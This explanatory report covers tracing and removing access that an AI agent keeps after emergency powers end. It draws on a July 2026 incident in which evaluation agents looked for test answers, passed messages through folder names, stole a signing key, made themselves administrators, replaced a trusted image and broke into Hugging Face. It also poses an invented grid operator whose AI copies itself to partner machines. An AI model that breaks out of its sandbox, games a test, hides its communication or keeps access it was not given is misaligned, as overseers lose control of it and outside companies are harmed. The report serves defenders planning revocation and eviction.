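# Tracing and dismantling footholds an AI acquired under emergency authority

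## What an emergency grant leaves behind

An AI agent is a program, built on a language model, that can run commands and operate other software with little human help. Organisations have begun to use such agents to defend computer networks, mostly under restrictions. For example, the agent may read logs and raise an alarm, while a human analyst decides on any change to a system. An emergency grant is a temporary widening of what an AI system may do, made for a crisis and meant to end with it. The strongest case for one is an attack by a hostile AI that moves faster than people can approve countermeasures. The defending AI's overseers lift some of its restrictions, it acts on its own for hours or days, and the overseers restore the restrictions when the attack ends.

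Restoring the restrictions limits what the AI may do from then on but does not undo what it set up during the emergency. In a few days of wide powers, an AI could open accounts, rent computing power, start further AI processes, copy the model to other machines and sign contracts with suppliers. Many of these would keep working after the grant ends, because ordinary accounts and leases do not refer to the grant or expire with it. Security engineers call a durable means of access a foothold. The problem is to find and remove these footholds while keeping the repairs and services that people still need.

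### Proposals, and the nearest practice

A short search of public sources at the end of November 2026 found no documented case of an AI system receiving wider powers for a crisis and then losing them. Such a case may well exist, since the search would not have found classified deployments. The best published support for this lack of public cases is *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026), which examined the defensive AI that governments have disclosed, including tools of the National Security Agency (NSA) and of CISA, the US cyberdefence agency. Every system it found detects and alerts, and leaves authority over each action with an analyst. With no autonomous defender to assess, the paper invented one with logged actions, a 30-day legislative review and a kill switch. All three raters in an independent check still put that invented system below the paper's threshold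 for human control.

Townhall's *How the White House Is Leveling Up Cybersecurity Efforts* (2026) describes a reorganisation at the White House and 200 "mission-critical" staff for CISA, with 400 or more to follow. These measures all concern people, although the outages and cyberattacks of November 2026 might have been an occasion to grant an AI emergency authority.

Published proposals are almost as scarce. Michael Vermeer, who compared technical ways of stopping a rogue AI, considers releasing a specialised AI to hunt it down, but calls the idea speculative and warns that the hunter could itself escape control. His proposal is for a new tool, and he does not describe lifting an existing system's restrictions for a set time. Emergency provisions in legislation would restrict AI rather than give it more authority. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill from two US congressmen, would require developers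 to keep the technical means to throttle, suspend or shut down their models, according to Computer Weekly's *US government to consider AI Kill Switch law*.

The pressure that would produce a grant is much easier to find. In July 2026 an AI-run attack broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Its responders sent the attacker's commands to commercial models for analysis, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the team switched to a freely downloadable model on its own machines. In Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026), the company's chief executive argues that defenders need the same capabilities as attackers who ignore guardrails. At a conference panel covered in ExecutiveGov's *Intelligence Community CIOs Warn Autonomous AI Agents Are Reshaping Cyber Threat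 Landscape*, one US intelligence technology chief asked for clearly defined limits on autonomous systems, and another spoke of building systems that respond to malicious activity within microseconds. No analyst can approve a response that quickly, so an agency that wants both limits and speed has to settle the limits beforehand or lift them when the attack comes.

The closest practical example is Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for vetted cyber defenders. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were facing high refusal rates from leading models, and Daybreak loosens the safeguards for those OpenAI approves. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of requests for advanced attack techniques, such as bypassing a login. The general model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them, or 2.0%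 with the programme's lower access tier, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model trained for the higher tier, completed 95.0%. OpenAI concedes that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risk "whether from misuse or misalignment". It has urged customers to switch their agents from full-access mode to one that reviews riskier actions before they run.

In November OpenAI went further and released GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of vetted customers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that the company rated the model "Critical", one level above the "High" rating of its previous cyber model. Some Daybreak users work in something close to a permanent crisis. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* describes how Ukraine's digital ministry uses Daybreak to protect civilian infrastructure under persistent attack.

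Still, Daybreak is not an emergency grant, because its approval is standing and no crisis starts or ends it. It also changes what a model will agree to do, whereas an emergency grant would change which systems the AI may enter and alter. According to OpenAI's help page for the programme, access does not authorise work on systems the customer has no right to test. Reduced refusals are off by default, and a user can switch them on for a single request. Switching them off again is just as easy, but it would not affect an account that an agent had opened an hour earlier.

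Two similar episodes did not involve an emergency grant of powers to an AI. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, reported that NSA staff lost the use of an Anthropic model; no AI lost powers of its own. The OpenAI agents behind the July break-in ran "under reduced cyber refusals", in the words of the training organisation SANS, but this was for a capability test.

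### Credentials, subagents and delegation

A computer system cannot directly identify who is asking for access. It checks a credential, which is a password, key or token that it accepts as proof of permission, and admits whoever presents a valid one. Programs have credentials too. A service account is an account for a program, such as a nightly backup, and it may stay active for years without anybody looking at it.

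Some credentials are made with a signing key, a secret that lets its holder create new valid credentials. The holder writes a token stating, for example, that the bearer is an administrator until Friday, and signs it. Other systems check the signature, but in many designs they do not look the token up in a central list, so it works even if nobody recorded it.

Agents rarely work alone. A subagent is an AI process that another AI process starts to do part of its work, and delegation means handing over some of one's authority so that the work can go ahead. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field, defines the related terms. Authority is the whole range of resources someone may reach and effects they may produce. A permission covers one specific operation. A grant passes part of a user's authority to an agent under stated conditions. An approval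 is an explicit confirmation, from the user or a designated reviewer, that allows a sensitive operation or expands the grant. In those terms, an emergency grant is a very broad grant whose main condition is an end date, and it waives approvals the AI would normally have to wait for.

Such conditions are hard to enforce remotely. Zhou and Zhang point out that a delegated agent can carry on after its parent has changed plans, that stored results can survive the loss of access to their source, and that a retry can repeat an operation whose outcome is unknown. Their running example is an office assistant that drafts a report and sends it for review. The same would be true of an AI that controls a network, where a retry might restart a machine instead of sending a second email.

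### What counts as a foothold

Here, a foothold is anything durable that lets the AI, a copy, a subagent or a successor keep acting or regain access after the grant ends. Many things that outlast a crisis allow neither, so they are not footholds.

Take a server that the AI patched during the attack. The patch is durable, and probably welcome, but it gives the AI no means of acting, so it is an effect and not a foothold. Now suppose the AI also created a maintenance account on that server in order to install the patch. The account is a foothold, even if the AI never means to use it again, because whoever holds its password can log in next month. The two came out of the same piece of work and may sit next to each other in the same log. (A patch can also hide a foothold, if it opens a remote connection or adds a name to the list of administrators. An investigator has to look at what the change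 does, whatever its label.)

A signing key is a foothold that can produce others. If the AI keeps a copy of the key, it can issue itself a new credential even after every account it opened has been closed. Copying a key may leave no trace on the original, so it is difficult to show that no copy survives.

Notes can be hard to classify. Suppose the AI kept a running file about the attack and a later model can read it. A password in that file is a foothold, while a list of which machines failed and when is just a useful record. The file might instead mention an unrepaired flaw in a partner's login page, or a supplier who restores access after a phone call. Under the definition, that is also a foothold if some later model can read the file and use the route, so the answer depends partly on the reader and can change when a more capable model arrives. Because such notes may be the best evidence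 of what else the AI did, it is more sensible to move them out of reach of any model and keep them for the investigators than to delete them all.

Contracts need the same care. A contract for a monitoring service leaves the AI with a foothold if the service takes its instructions from an address the AI controls, but a contract to deliver spare transformers does not.

Footholds also differ in how the AI came by them, and here three labels help:

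- **Granted:** the overseers handed it over, such as an administrator password supplied at the start.
- **Created with permission:** the AI made or bought it, and the grant allowed that.
- **Taken beyond permission:** the AI obtained it although the grant did not allow it, for instance by using a password it came across in a file.

The third label exists because an agent may be able to do things it isn't allowed to do. An administrator account, for example, usually gives its holder access to far more than they are allowed to use. The resulting risks include "scope creep" and "privilege compromise", both listed in government guidance on AI agents from the US and four allies, according to National Law Review's *U.S. and Allies Release “Careful Adoption” Guidance for Agentic AI* (2026).

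People will often disagree about which of the last two labels applies. Emergency instructions are written in a hurry and in general terms, and Zhou and Zhang observe that even in routine work, an agent's plan is often incomplete when the agent receives its authority. If the instruction was to do whatever keeps the network running, it arguably covered renting a cluster of computers abroad. Broad wording makes more of the AI's acquisitions legitimate on paper, but it doesn't make them easier to find.

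The labels mainly help with finding the footholds. Overseers should already have a list of what they handed over. Anything the AI created openly should appear in the logs of the systems it used, but something it took may appear nowhere, or only under another user's name. The labels don't determine what to remove, because even a granted password has to be revoked when the grant ends, and an account the AI had no right to open might be running something people need.

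### Why this differs from evicting an intruder

Security teams routinely remove footholds. After the recent July break-in, for example, Hugging Face says that it eradicated the attacker's foothold across the affected clusters, rebuilt the compromised machines, and revoked and replaced the affected credentials. It then began replacing other secrets as a precaution. A team has no obligation to keep anything an intruder installed, so when in doubt it can wipe the machine. Wiping too much means extra work and lost service.

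That reasoning fails after an emergency grant. Much of what the AI acquired was lawful at the time, and some of it should stay. Restoring every affected server from a backup made before the crisis would remove the patches that stopped the attack and reopen the original vulnerability. Suppliers have also signed contracts, partners have connected their systems, and acts done under emergency powers can remain legally binding after the powers lapse.

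So each item needs its own decision, which depends on whether it has independent support, meaning a separate, still valid authorisation that justifies keeping it after the emergency grant is withdrawn. If the operator's engineers want to keep the maintenance account, someone with the authority to approve it must give it a new approval. The engineers must also replace its credential, since the AI knows the old one.

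An emergency grant also changes detection. Investigators hunting an intruder look for things that do not belong, such as a login from a strange address or a tool no employee would install. But an account that an authorised administrator created with the ordinary tools looks like every other account. The overseers do have advantages that Hugging Face lacked. They know which AI acted and when its powers began, and they could have made record-keeping a condition of the grant. These advantages help a good deal, but only if somebody planned for them before the crisis.

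### An invented example: the grid operator

The following case is invented. A regional electricity operator finds a hostile AI inside the network that controls its substations. It gives its own defensive AI administrator authority for 72 hours, which allows the AI to create accounts, install software and change settings across the network, and to buy what it needs. The written instruction is to protect the operator's network "and its connections". The defence succeeds. At hour 72 the operator withdraws the authority, and this is what remains:

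| Left behind | After hour 72 | Who else relies on it |
|---|---|---|
| 40 service accounts | Still accept their credentials | The control room, which now uses some of them for backups and monitoring |
| 12 subagents | Carry on with the tasks the AI gave them | Engineers waiting for half-finished repairs |
| 3 rented clusters of computers | Run until the lease or the money runs out | The control network, whose incoming traffic one of them filters |
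| 2 copies of the AI at partner utilities | Run on machines the operator does not control | The partners, who use them for their own defence |
| 5 supplier contracts | Bind the operator to pay and the suppliers to deliver | The suppliers and their staff |
| 1 signing key | Makes new credentials that the operator's systems accept | Field crews, whose devices carry credentials signed with it |

This table lists what a perfect investigation would find, but on the morning after the grant ends the operator knows only about some of the accounts, most of the contracts and whatever the AI chose to report. Its lawyers and engineers already disagree about whether the AI was allowed to make the two copies of itself. The lawyers think it was, because they read "and its connections" as covering links to the partner utilities. The engineers say nobody meant to let the AI reproduce itself. The AI did have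 permission to make the signing key, which it created in the first few hours to get credentials to the field crews quickly. If either copy of the AI has that key, it could sign in as any of the operator's administrators.

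## How removed access came back: the July 2026 clean-up at OpenAI

In July 2026, agents running one of OpenAI's experimental models found a signing key that earlier agents had left on an internal server and used it to make themselves administrators. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI's staff had removed a different set of footholds from the same service and rebuilt it. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face break-in gives dates and counts for both clean-ups, and is probably the best public record of people removing footholds that AI agents had made.

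Most of the evidence about the clean-up is OpenAI's own account. The company hired the security firm CrowdStrike to help validate its key findings, and two AI safety research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated independently. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), the two groups spent six days reconstructing how the agents organised themselves and broke into real systems. That work concerned the agents' behaviour rather than the clean-up. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Anthropic and Meta have also said their models hacked real systems during testing. Comparing their clean-ups with OpenAI's would help show which difficulties are typical.

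The OpenAI agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can attack vulnerable software. Each worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep it off the open internet. It fetched the software it needed from a package server, an internal store of program libraries, and many sandboxes shared a single login to that server. OpenAI's models have never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of those 198 may be impossible. Of the tasks agents discussed with each other, 93% came from those 198. The agents were looking for the answers, and the package server was one of the few places they could all reach.

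### The first clean-up, 5 to 8 July

Late on 4 July the package server stopped working under the volume of agent activity. Responders investigating on 5 July found a persistent user account and repositories (storage areas on the server) that nobody had authorised, as well as changed settings and plugins that could run commands on the machine. The account and the plugins were clearly footholds. According to OpenAI's chronology, agents created two administrator accounts on 26 June, so they had held this access for nine days.

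OpenAI took the server offline the same day, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. The team had a rebuilt server running by 01:16 UTC on 6 July, less than five and a half hours after opening a security incident. They removed the shared login from new workloads and blocked the paths by which agents had become administrators. The repair seemed to hold at first. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the new server failed around midday, and the cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

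An agent reached the public internet at 00:06 on 8 July. That afternoon, agents resumed leaving each other messages on the rebuilt server, now in folder names instead of files. By 11 July they were running commands on Hugging Face's machines.

As far as OpenAI's account shows, the old accounts and plugins did not survive the rebuild, and the agents got out through a different, previously unknown flaw. The clean-up removed what the agents had built but left similar agents working on the same kind of test. Some of these agents ran on a research model trained during the weeks when the message board and the internet connection were available. OpenAI later found that this kind of out-of-bounds probing had increased during part of the training that produced that model.

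The same could happen after an emergency grant, because the AI may well keep working once the grant has ended. Its overseers could delete every account it made, but it would still know how to get another. It is harder to judge from this case how likely the AI would be to try, because the models ran with reduced safeguards. In OpenAI's later tests, their tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software used in the company's products. But an emergency grant also lifts restrictions, so the conditions for an AI defending a network in a crisis may be closer to those in this case than an ordinary product's are.

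The responders also lacked information that some of their colleagues had. An internal team had seen an agent using the improvised message board in late May. On 27 June an alert led responders to the same board, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. Axios counts both among the warnings OpenAI missed. Even on 5 and 6 July, by OpenAI's account, the leaders of incident response did not see how much the communication between agents mattered. They repaired one compromised server, but they were dealing with a group of agents that shared their discoveries.

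### A key left in a cache

On 13 July agents took the key that the rebuilt server used to sign its administrator credentials. Key material and code for making credentials from it ended up in the server's cache (a store of files kept for quick reuse), in a part that anyone who could reach the server could read without logging in. On 19 July agents in a separate test run found this material, apparently the key taken six days earlier. These agents ran on a different model, from the same family as OpenAI's next release, Astra. They made a new administrator credential, and the server accepted it.

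This was a leftover, but the first clean-up had not overlooked it, because the theft came a week after the rebuild. OpenAI points out that the agents did not need to maintain an implant (a hidden program on the target), since they could generate new administrator credentials whenever they wanted. Between 13 and 19 July, a search for strange programs or unknown accounts could have missed the foothold entirely, because it was a file. Any agent able to read the file could use it, whether or not the earlier agents had meant to leave it for others.

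From 9 July, agents also worked on replacing the same cache's copy of a trusted software image, a ready-made package from which new programs start, and they succeeded in storing their own version under the trusted name. Any later test that requested the trusted image could have received and run theirs, though OpenAI found no evidence that this happened. This kind of foothold is even less visible because it involves no account or running process, so it would not appear in an inventory of accounts or a list of running programs. It takes effect only when an ordinary job requests the image.

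### What OpenAI removed on 20 July

OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about unusual account activity at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. An agent created another administrator account at 16:48, and responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37. They deleted that account at 00:55 the next morning. In the first hours of 20 July, according to OpenAI, they terminated six pods that models had created (a pod is a unit in which a cluster of machines runs programs). They disabled 311 repositories that had served as the message board and removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created.

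They could do this within hours partly because they did not first have to check whether each account had legitimate users. After an emergency grant, overseers would have to make that check, and the accounts would stay open in the meantime unless the overseers could suspend them safely.

The counts are also incomplete. The published chronology records the creation of only one administrator account after the 6 July rebuild, on 19 July. OpenAI gives no dates for the others, some of which may have existed for days. An entry for 17:11 on 19 July records that agent-created pods and storage volumes were deleted, 26 minutes before the responders began stopping the runs, but not who deleted them. If the agents did, the six pods counted are only those left when the responders arrived.

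On 19 July agents read 956 entries in OpenAI's store of passwords and keys, including credentials for the sensors of its own monitoring tool. The agents may have kept copies, so the safe course is to replace all 956. OpenAI's account of its response doesn't mention replacing them, although the company may well have done so. The sensor credentials deserve particular care, because responders depend on that monitoring to check whether a clean-up has worked.

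This clean-up went well beyond the package server, unlike the first. OpenAI wiped and reinstalled the machines it knew the agents had compromised, then started a full rebuild of the affected cluster and its database and storage. Responders blocked the research sandboxes' access to the package server and later removed the server from that environment. Removing it closed some footholds without anyone having to find each one. For example, the year-long access tokens that the server had issued on 9 July no longer gave access to anything in that environment.

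OpenAI also stopped the agents themselves this time. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the family of research models, though another saved version turned up on 29 July. On 25 July the company stopped all training and use of the model that had driven most of the break-in. Stopping the agents is the largest difference from 7 July, when the same sort of agents went back to work on a clean server. OpenAI reports only that it started a rebuild and removed "known footholds". It has not shown that there were no others.

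### Material outside OpenAI's control

From 9 to 13 July, the agents stored credentials, results and attack files outside OpenAI's network, in an account at another company that OpenAI calls Organization 1. The account belonged to an ordinary user whose login details had already leaked onto the internet. Responders identified the account by analysing a file the agents had stored there.

OpenAI also found that agents had sent a signing key from the package server to an external site. Wiping the server would not have removed that copy, and searching the whole company would not have found it. The remedy for a stolen signing key is therefore to replace it and make every system reject the old one, so that every copy is useless wherever it is. If OpenAI had known of the theft on 13 July and replaced the key that day, the file in the cache would have been harmless on 19 July.

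OpenAI's responders preserved the public files in the outside account before removing them. The files included Hugging Face credentials, and when OpenAI got in touch, Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them. Hugging Face's own investigation had also found the same outside account and the name of OpenAI's package server. Until this exchange, neither company had known that they were working on the same incident. Deleting the files without preserving them would have removed the immediate danger, but the companies might then have missed the connection.

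Hugging Face had started its own clean-up before its disclosure on 16 July. Its task was larger in some ways, because agents had run code on 41 of its production servers and collected credentials for its cloud accounts, code repositories, messaging system and private network. They had also used a stolen key to enrol an outside machine in that network. In many such networks, cancelling the key does not remove a machine that has already joined, so responders have to look for enrolled machines as well as stolen keys.

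### Containment, eviction and the order of removal

Containment temporarily stops an intruder from doing further harm, for example by disconnecting a machine, stopping a process or blocking a network route. Eviction removes the intruder's means of coming back. This distinction is common in security work. CISA's *Eviction Strategies Tool*, a free planning aid from 2025, also separates eviction from eradication. It uses "eradication" mainly for removing technical leftovers such as malware, and "eviction" for a coordinated effort to remove a particular actor and prevent its return.

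On that usage, OpenAI contained the problem on 5 July by taking the server offline. It then rebuilt the server, which eradicated what it had found. But it didn't evict the agents, because it restarted the evaluations without knowing how the agents worked together or what else they could exploit.

Eviction also has to happen in the right order, because an agent can use either the signing key or an administrator account to regain the other. If responders delete all 22 administrator accounts while an agent still holds the key, it can make new access. If they replace the key while a hostile administrator account is still open, that account may be able to read the new one. Responders therefore first cut off everything that could use the key or the accounts, then replace the key, delete the accounts and reconnect last.

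CISA's *Eviction Guidance for Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise* follows this logic. CISA published it in May 2021, after Russian intelligence had entered several US government agencies through malicious code in SolarWinds' network-management software. The agency says that the steps must follow the given order. Shortened, they are:

1. Disconnect the network from the internet.
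2. Reset the account that issues login tickets, wait for the reset to finish, and reset it again.
3. Remove the malware and back doors already found, if need be while the resets spread.
4. Check network devices, and cancel any login tokens that nobody can account for.
5. Wipe and reinstall altered machines.
6. Replace passwords, keys and other secrets.
7. Separate the cloud systems from the office network, secure their administrator accounts, and then revoke all existing cloud tokens.
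8. Restart every machine and verify each step before reconnecting.

The ticket-issuing account in step 2 serves the same purpose as the signing key on OpenAI's package server. It needs two resets because, after the first, the system still accepts tickets made with the previous password. The same reasoning applies on a smaller scale in step 7, where an intruder who still controls a cloud administrator account could replace a revoked token.

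When CISA released its 2025 tool, its head of threat hunting said the agency had seen organisations struggle to identify the right steps and put them in the right order.

The older guidance fits AI agents least well on timing. CISA calls for a thorough investigation before eviction starts. Responders trace which credentials the compromised server held, which systems those credentials opened, and so on from there. If they cannot confirm that all of this activity was harmless, they should assume the intruder has the highest level of access. Federal agencies could take up to 90 days after discovering further intruder activity to finish the whole process. At Hugging Face, the agents went from a single compromised program to administrator access across several clusters in less than 13 hours.

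MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face* reports that the agent rebuilt its access whenever defenders closed one path, so closing routes one at a time did not keep it out. Against an opponent this fast, it makes sense to disconnect early and investigate afterwards, even though some disconnections will prove unnecessary. The overseers of an emergency grant know when it will end, so they have the better option of tracing credentials and preparing replacements while it is still running.

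### Selective removal or a complete rebuild

Selective removal means finding and removing each foothold while leaving the rest of the system in place. A complete rebuild replaces the system from a clean source, so responders don't need to know everything the intruder did to it. In December 2020, days after the SolarWinds discovery, CISA leaned strongly towards rebuilding. It warned that if an intruder had administrator credentials, fixing individual accounts or servers "will likely not lead to the adversary's removal from the network", and advised that a full rebuild is in many cases the safest action. Krebs on Security's *VMware Flaw a Vector in SolarWinds Breach?* (2020) quotes the guidance.

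The May 2021 guidance is more selective about machines. CISA tells agencies to wipe any machine the intruder altered, but a machine on which the intruder only read data may not need wiping. An agency that can authoritatively identify every compromised machine and account may disconnect only those. CISA is much stricter about credentials and wants nearly all of them replaced. This difference is sensible because an altered machine often shows signs of the change, but nothing about a password shows whether it has been stolen.

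Hugging Face found that altered machines can be hard to recognise. The agents had scattered code from security exercises across its systems, and this code closely resembled rootkits, which are programs that hide an intruder's presence. The team could not always tell the two apart, so it rebuilt any system it had doubts about. That came to around a third of its infrastructure, according to Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face*, a second-hand account that draws on The Register's coverage of an industry post-mortem.

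This happened despite unusually good evidence. According to Hugging Face's timeline in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the company recovered the agent's logs from a sandbox the agent had used, reconstructed about 17,600 actions and matched them with its platform logs. With help from AI models, it did in hours an analysis that would usually take days. But a list of actions doesn't show what every file on every machine is for. The overseers of an emergency grant should likewise expect to have both good logs and some systems that nobody can explain.

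The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) lists mass credential rotation and immutable infrastructure among the measures that worked. With immutable infrastructure, staff make changes to the image a machine starts from and then replace the machine, rather than altering it while it runs. An organisation that works this way already has clean images and practice in using them, so it can rebuild a suspect system with far less effort than one that has adjusted its servers by hand for years.

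Rebuilding did not close the flaw through which agents left OpenAI's new server, and it could not have affected the storage account at the other company. It is also disruptive. CISA expected its procedure to keep a network off the internet for three to five days, with senior leaders planning for this beforehand.

A rebuild after an emergency grant could also remove repairs that people want to keep, but immutable infrastructure would help prevent this. If the invented grid operator had required its AI to make repairs in the images, the operator could rebuild the machines, keep the patches and discard any changes the AI made elsewhere. Engineers would have to review the images first, because an image can carry a foothold into every machine that starts from it.

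CISA's 2025 tool would help with the technical side of such a plan. It draws on more than 100 countermeasures, each with notes on preparation and risks. The user describes what an intruder did, and the tool returns ways to contain and remove the intruder. But the grid operator would have to work out for itself which accounts the control room relies on and who can authorise keeping them.

A mixture seems best for the operator. It should first isolate the subagents and ask the partner utilities to isolate the two copies of the AI. Whatever else it decides, it should then replace the signing key and give the field crews new credentials at the same time. After that, it can rebuild the systems whose changes nobody can explain and decide about the 40 service accounts one at a time.

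## Lineage: recording which grant each account or resource came from

To decide what to do about the 40 service accounts, the grid operator needs both a snapshot inventory and lineage. The inventory shows what exists and who can reach what at one moment. Lineage is the recorded chain from an account, resource or process back to the grant and the action that produced it. Without lineage, an account that rests only on the emergency grant can look exactly like one that a manager has separately approved.

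### Identical permissions, opposite decisions

*ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a data export. An organisation gives Agent 1 the right to export data, and Agent 1 passes it on to Agent 2, which schedules an export for later. Before the export runs, the organisation withdraws the right from Agent 1. If Agent 2 held the right only through Agent 1, the export must not run. If the organisation had also given Agent 2 the right directly, the export may go ahead. Before the withdrawal, an inventory would look the same in both cases, because both agents can export data.

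The operator could face the same problem with a backup account. Suppose the AI created the account under the emergency grant and the head of operations separately approved it on the second day. The operator should keep that account after hour 72, but should remove any account that has the same permissions without a separate approval.

In the model behind the example, a principal is anyone or anything that can hold a right, such as a person, an account or an agent. One principal, the root, always holds every right. A direct grant of a right is an arrow from one principal to another, and a principal holds the right if a path of arrows leads to it from the root. Whoever holds the right can use it, pass it on, or withdraw a grant they made earlier.

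Systems differ in how they treat the arrows further down the path. In the cascading version of the model, a principal that loses the right also loses every grant it made. In the persistent version, those arrows stay in storage and work again if the principal regains the right. The persistent version would be dangerous for an emergency grant, because a second emergency could restore every grant the AI made during the first.

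Choi and colleagues then ask how much information a list of permissions can leave out. They assume a better list than most real inventories, one that shows for every pair of principals whether a path leads from one to the other. Their first theorem is that with N principals besides the root, and a single right, at least 2^(N(N−1)/2) different states can produce the same list. Two states are different if some future series of grants, withdrawals and uses would be valid after one but not after the other.

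The proof is short enough to sketch:

1. Put the principals in a line, with the root first, and let each one grant the right to the next. Everyone can now reach everyone further along.
2. Add shortcuts, meaning arrows that skip at least one principal. There are N(N−1)/2 possible shortcuts. Adding any selection of them leaves the reachability picture unchanged, because the line already connects the same people.
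3. To test for one particular shortcut, withdraw every other arrow into the principal where it ends, and let that principal try to use the right. The attempt succeeds only if the shortcut was there.

Each shortcut therefore either exists or doesn't, the picture doesn't show which, and a later decision may depend on it. With N = 2 there is one possible shortcut, and the states with and without it are the two versions of the export example.

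### Storing the history is cheap

For the operator's 40 accounts and one right, the formula gives 40 × 39 / 2 = 780 possible shortcuts. The number of states that could produce the same reachability picture has 235 digits, but telling them apart takes 780 bits, which is less than 100 bytes. A hundred rights would need less than 10 kilobytes. A practical record with names, dates and reasons would be larger but would still fit on any laptop.

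The model depends on every grant and withdrawal being recorded and none being forged. Capturing every event is difficult on a real network because dozens of systems, some belonging to suppliers, create accounts. A single missed grant can reverse a later decision.

A further theorem sets a minimum error rate when records are incomplete. Suppose every combination of shortcuts is equally likely and the operator has kept only half of the information, or 390 bits. When asked whether a randomly chosen shortcut existed, the operator will be wrong at least 11% of the time on average, however well it analyses what it kept. Real approvals follow patterns, so the true figure could be lower. But more analysis cannot recover a fact that nobody recorded; the operator would need to find a new source for it.

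Revocation makes the history necessary. If nobody ever loses a right, the system only has to record who holds it, which takes memory proportional to N, the number of accounts. Once grants can end, the system also has to record which account granted the right to which, and the memory needed grows with N². For 40 accounts, that is a rise from about 40 bits to about 1,600. Many organisations can manage for years with a plain list of who has access, because they rarely withdraw a right that somebody has passed on. An emergency grant ends with many such withdrawals.

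Limiting each principal to one direct grantor would reduce the memory to the order of N log N. But it would rule out a second approval alongside the first, which is how an account gains independent support after an emergency. The full record is so small that the memory saved is hardly worth that loss.

### Who should keep the record

An overseer might ask the AI instead of relying on a record. Choi and colleagues tested how well language models answer questions of this kind. They built pairs of cases with the same current permissions, later revocation and request, but opposite correct answers. A model got credit for a pair only if it answered both cases correctly.

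Four open-weight models (models that anyone can download) first saw an extract of the events of at most 256 tokens, or roughly 200 words. Three got none of the 16 pairs right, and the fourth got two. When the researchers added a trusted allow-or-deny decision for the request, the scores rose to 15 or 16 out of 16. That decision gave the models the answer, so the higher scores show only that they used it. With a dummy lookup in the same format but no information from the ledger, all four scored zero.

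The comparison with GPT-5.6 is more informative. The model got 30 of 32 pairs right from the full history and none from the extracts. The two cases in each pair had identical extracts, so no reader could have answered both correctly. The failures came from the missing history rather than the model's reasoning.

In another test, the models kept their own notes as events arrived. Qwen3.6 answered 57 of 96 pairs correctly and Gemma 4 answered 61, compared with 94 and 88 when they had an exact ledger, which would have fit in the space they had for notes. The cases were artificial and the models fairly small, and stronger models may well keep better notes. But an AI that is fighting an attack has other things to attend to, and it could leave a crucial grant out of its notes without intending to deceive.

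The researchers also separated deciding from acting. Qwen attempted eight unauthorised actions in each of two runs. All eight took effect in the run where the software carried out whatever the model chose, but none did in the run where it first checked each action against a ledger outside the model. Ordinary software should therefore keep the ledger for both purposes, and the AI should at most read it.

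### What a usable record contains

The ledger in *ResidualAuth* lists who issued each grant, who received it, what it covers and for what purpose, when it is valid, whether anyone has withdrawn it, and which earlier grant it rests on. That is enough to work out whether an account still has authority. After an emergency, somebody must also decide whether the account should continue, so the record needs a named person as well. For one of the operator's accounts it might look like this:

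| Field | Example entry | How it helps after hour 72 |
|---|---|---|
| Creator | Subagent 7, working for the defensive AI | Leads to other things subagent 7 made |
| Parent grant | Emergency grant | Puts the account on the list for review |
| Purpose | Install a patch on a substation server | Lets an engineer judge whether the job is finished |
| Time | Hour 9, minute 14 | Connects the account with entries in other logs |
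| Expiry | Hour 72 | Closes the account if nobody acts |
| Owner after the emergency | Head of control-room systems | Identifies who must approve or close it |

The expiry and the owner depend on each other. If all 40 accounts closed at hour 72 without warning, the control room would lose services it now relies on. An owner warned a day earlier can approve the useful accounts in time. Without an owner, somebody will probably extend all the deadlines at once to be safe, and the accounts will become permanent.

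When the owner does approve an account, the approval should be a new record with its own parent grant, and the old record should stay unchanged. Overwriting the old record would erase the evidence that the AI created the account and knew its password. Keeping two records also makes withdrawal simple, because the emergency grant can end while the new approval remains. VERA, a system in Zhou and Zhang's survey, similarly keeps an agent's access while another valid path supports it.

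*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes a sample record that lists the permissions requested separately from those granted. In the sample, a department's agent asks for another agent to be allowed to issue refunds and make payments of up to 5,000. Neither permission is granted, because the department's agent held no payment right that it could pass on. A request for a right that nobody in the chain ever held suggests that the instruction came from outside the chain.

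The sample record also has a field for the source of the instruction. The entry is "retrieved content", meaning that the agent found the instruction in material it was reading and did not receive it from its principal. This field could matter a great deal in the grid case, where the hostile AI might plant a line in a log file saying that a supplier needs a support account, and the defensive AI might read the line and create one. The creator would be genuine and the parent grant valid, so investigators could tell only from the instruction's source that the hostile AI had asked for the account.

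### Tagging at creation

The most reliable time to record which grant an account came from is when the account is created. The operator can set its account system to refuse any request that doesn't include a grant number, a purpose and an owner, and to write the record as it creates the account. The operator can do the same for new processes, rented computers and signed credentials. Nobody then has to work out the purpose weeks later, and the AI only has to add a few words to each request.

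Tagging works only where the operator controls the system. A cloud company's sign-up page has no field for an emergency grant number, and a partner utility may create an account for the AI after an email. If the AI takes something beyond its permission, there is no request to tag. The AI can also write a misleading purpose in a tag, although the operator's own software would still supply the time and the parent grant.

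Investigators can fill some of these gaps later by collecting logs from the affected systems and inferring what led to what, as Hugging Face did after the July break-in. Their reconstruction can include events that nobody thought to tag. But logs often lack the reason for an action, and they may not go back far enough.

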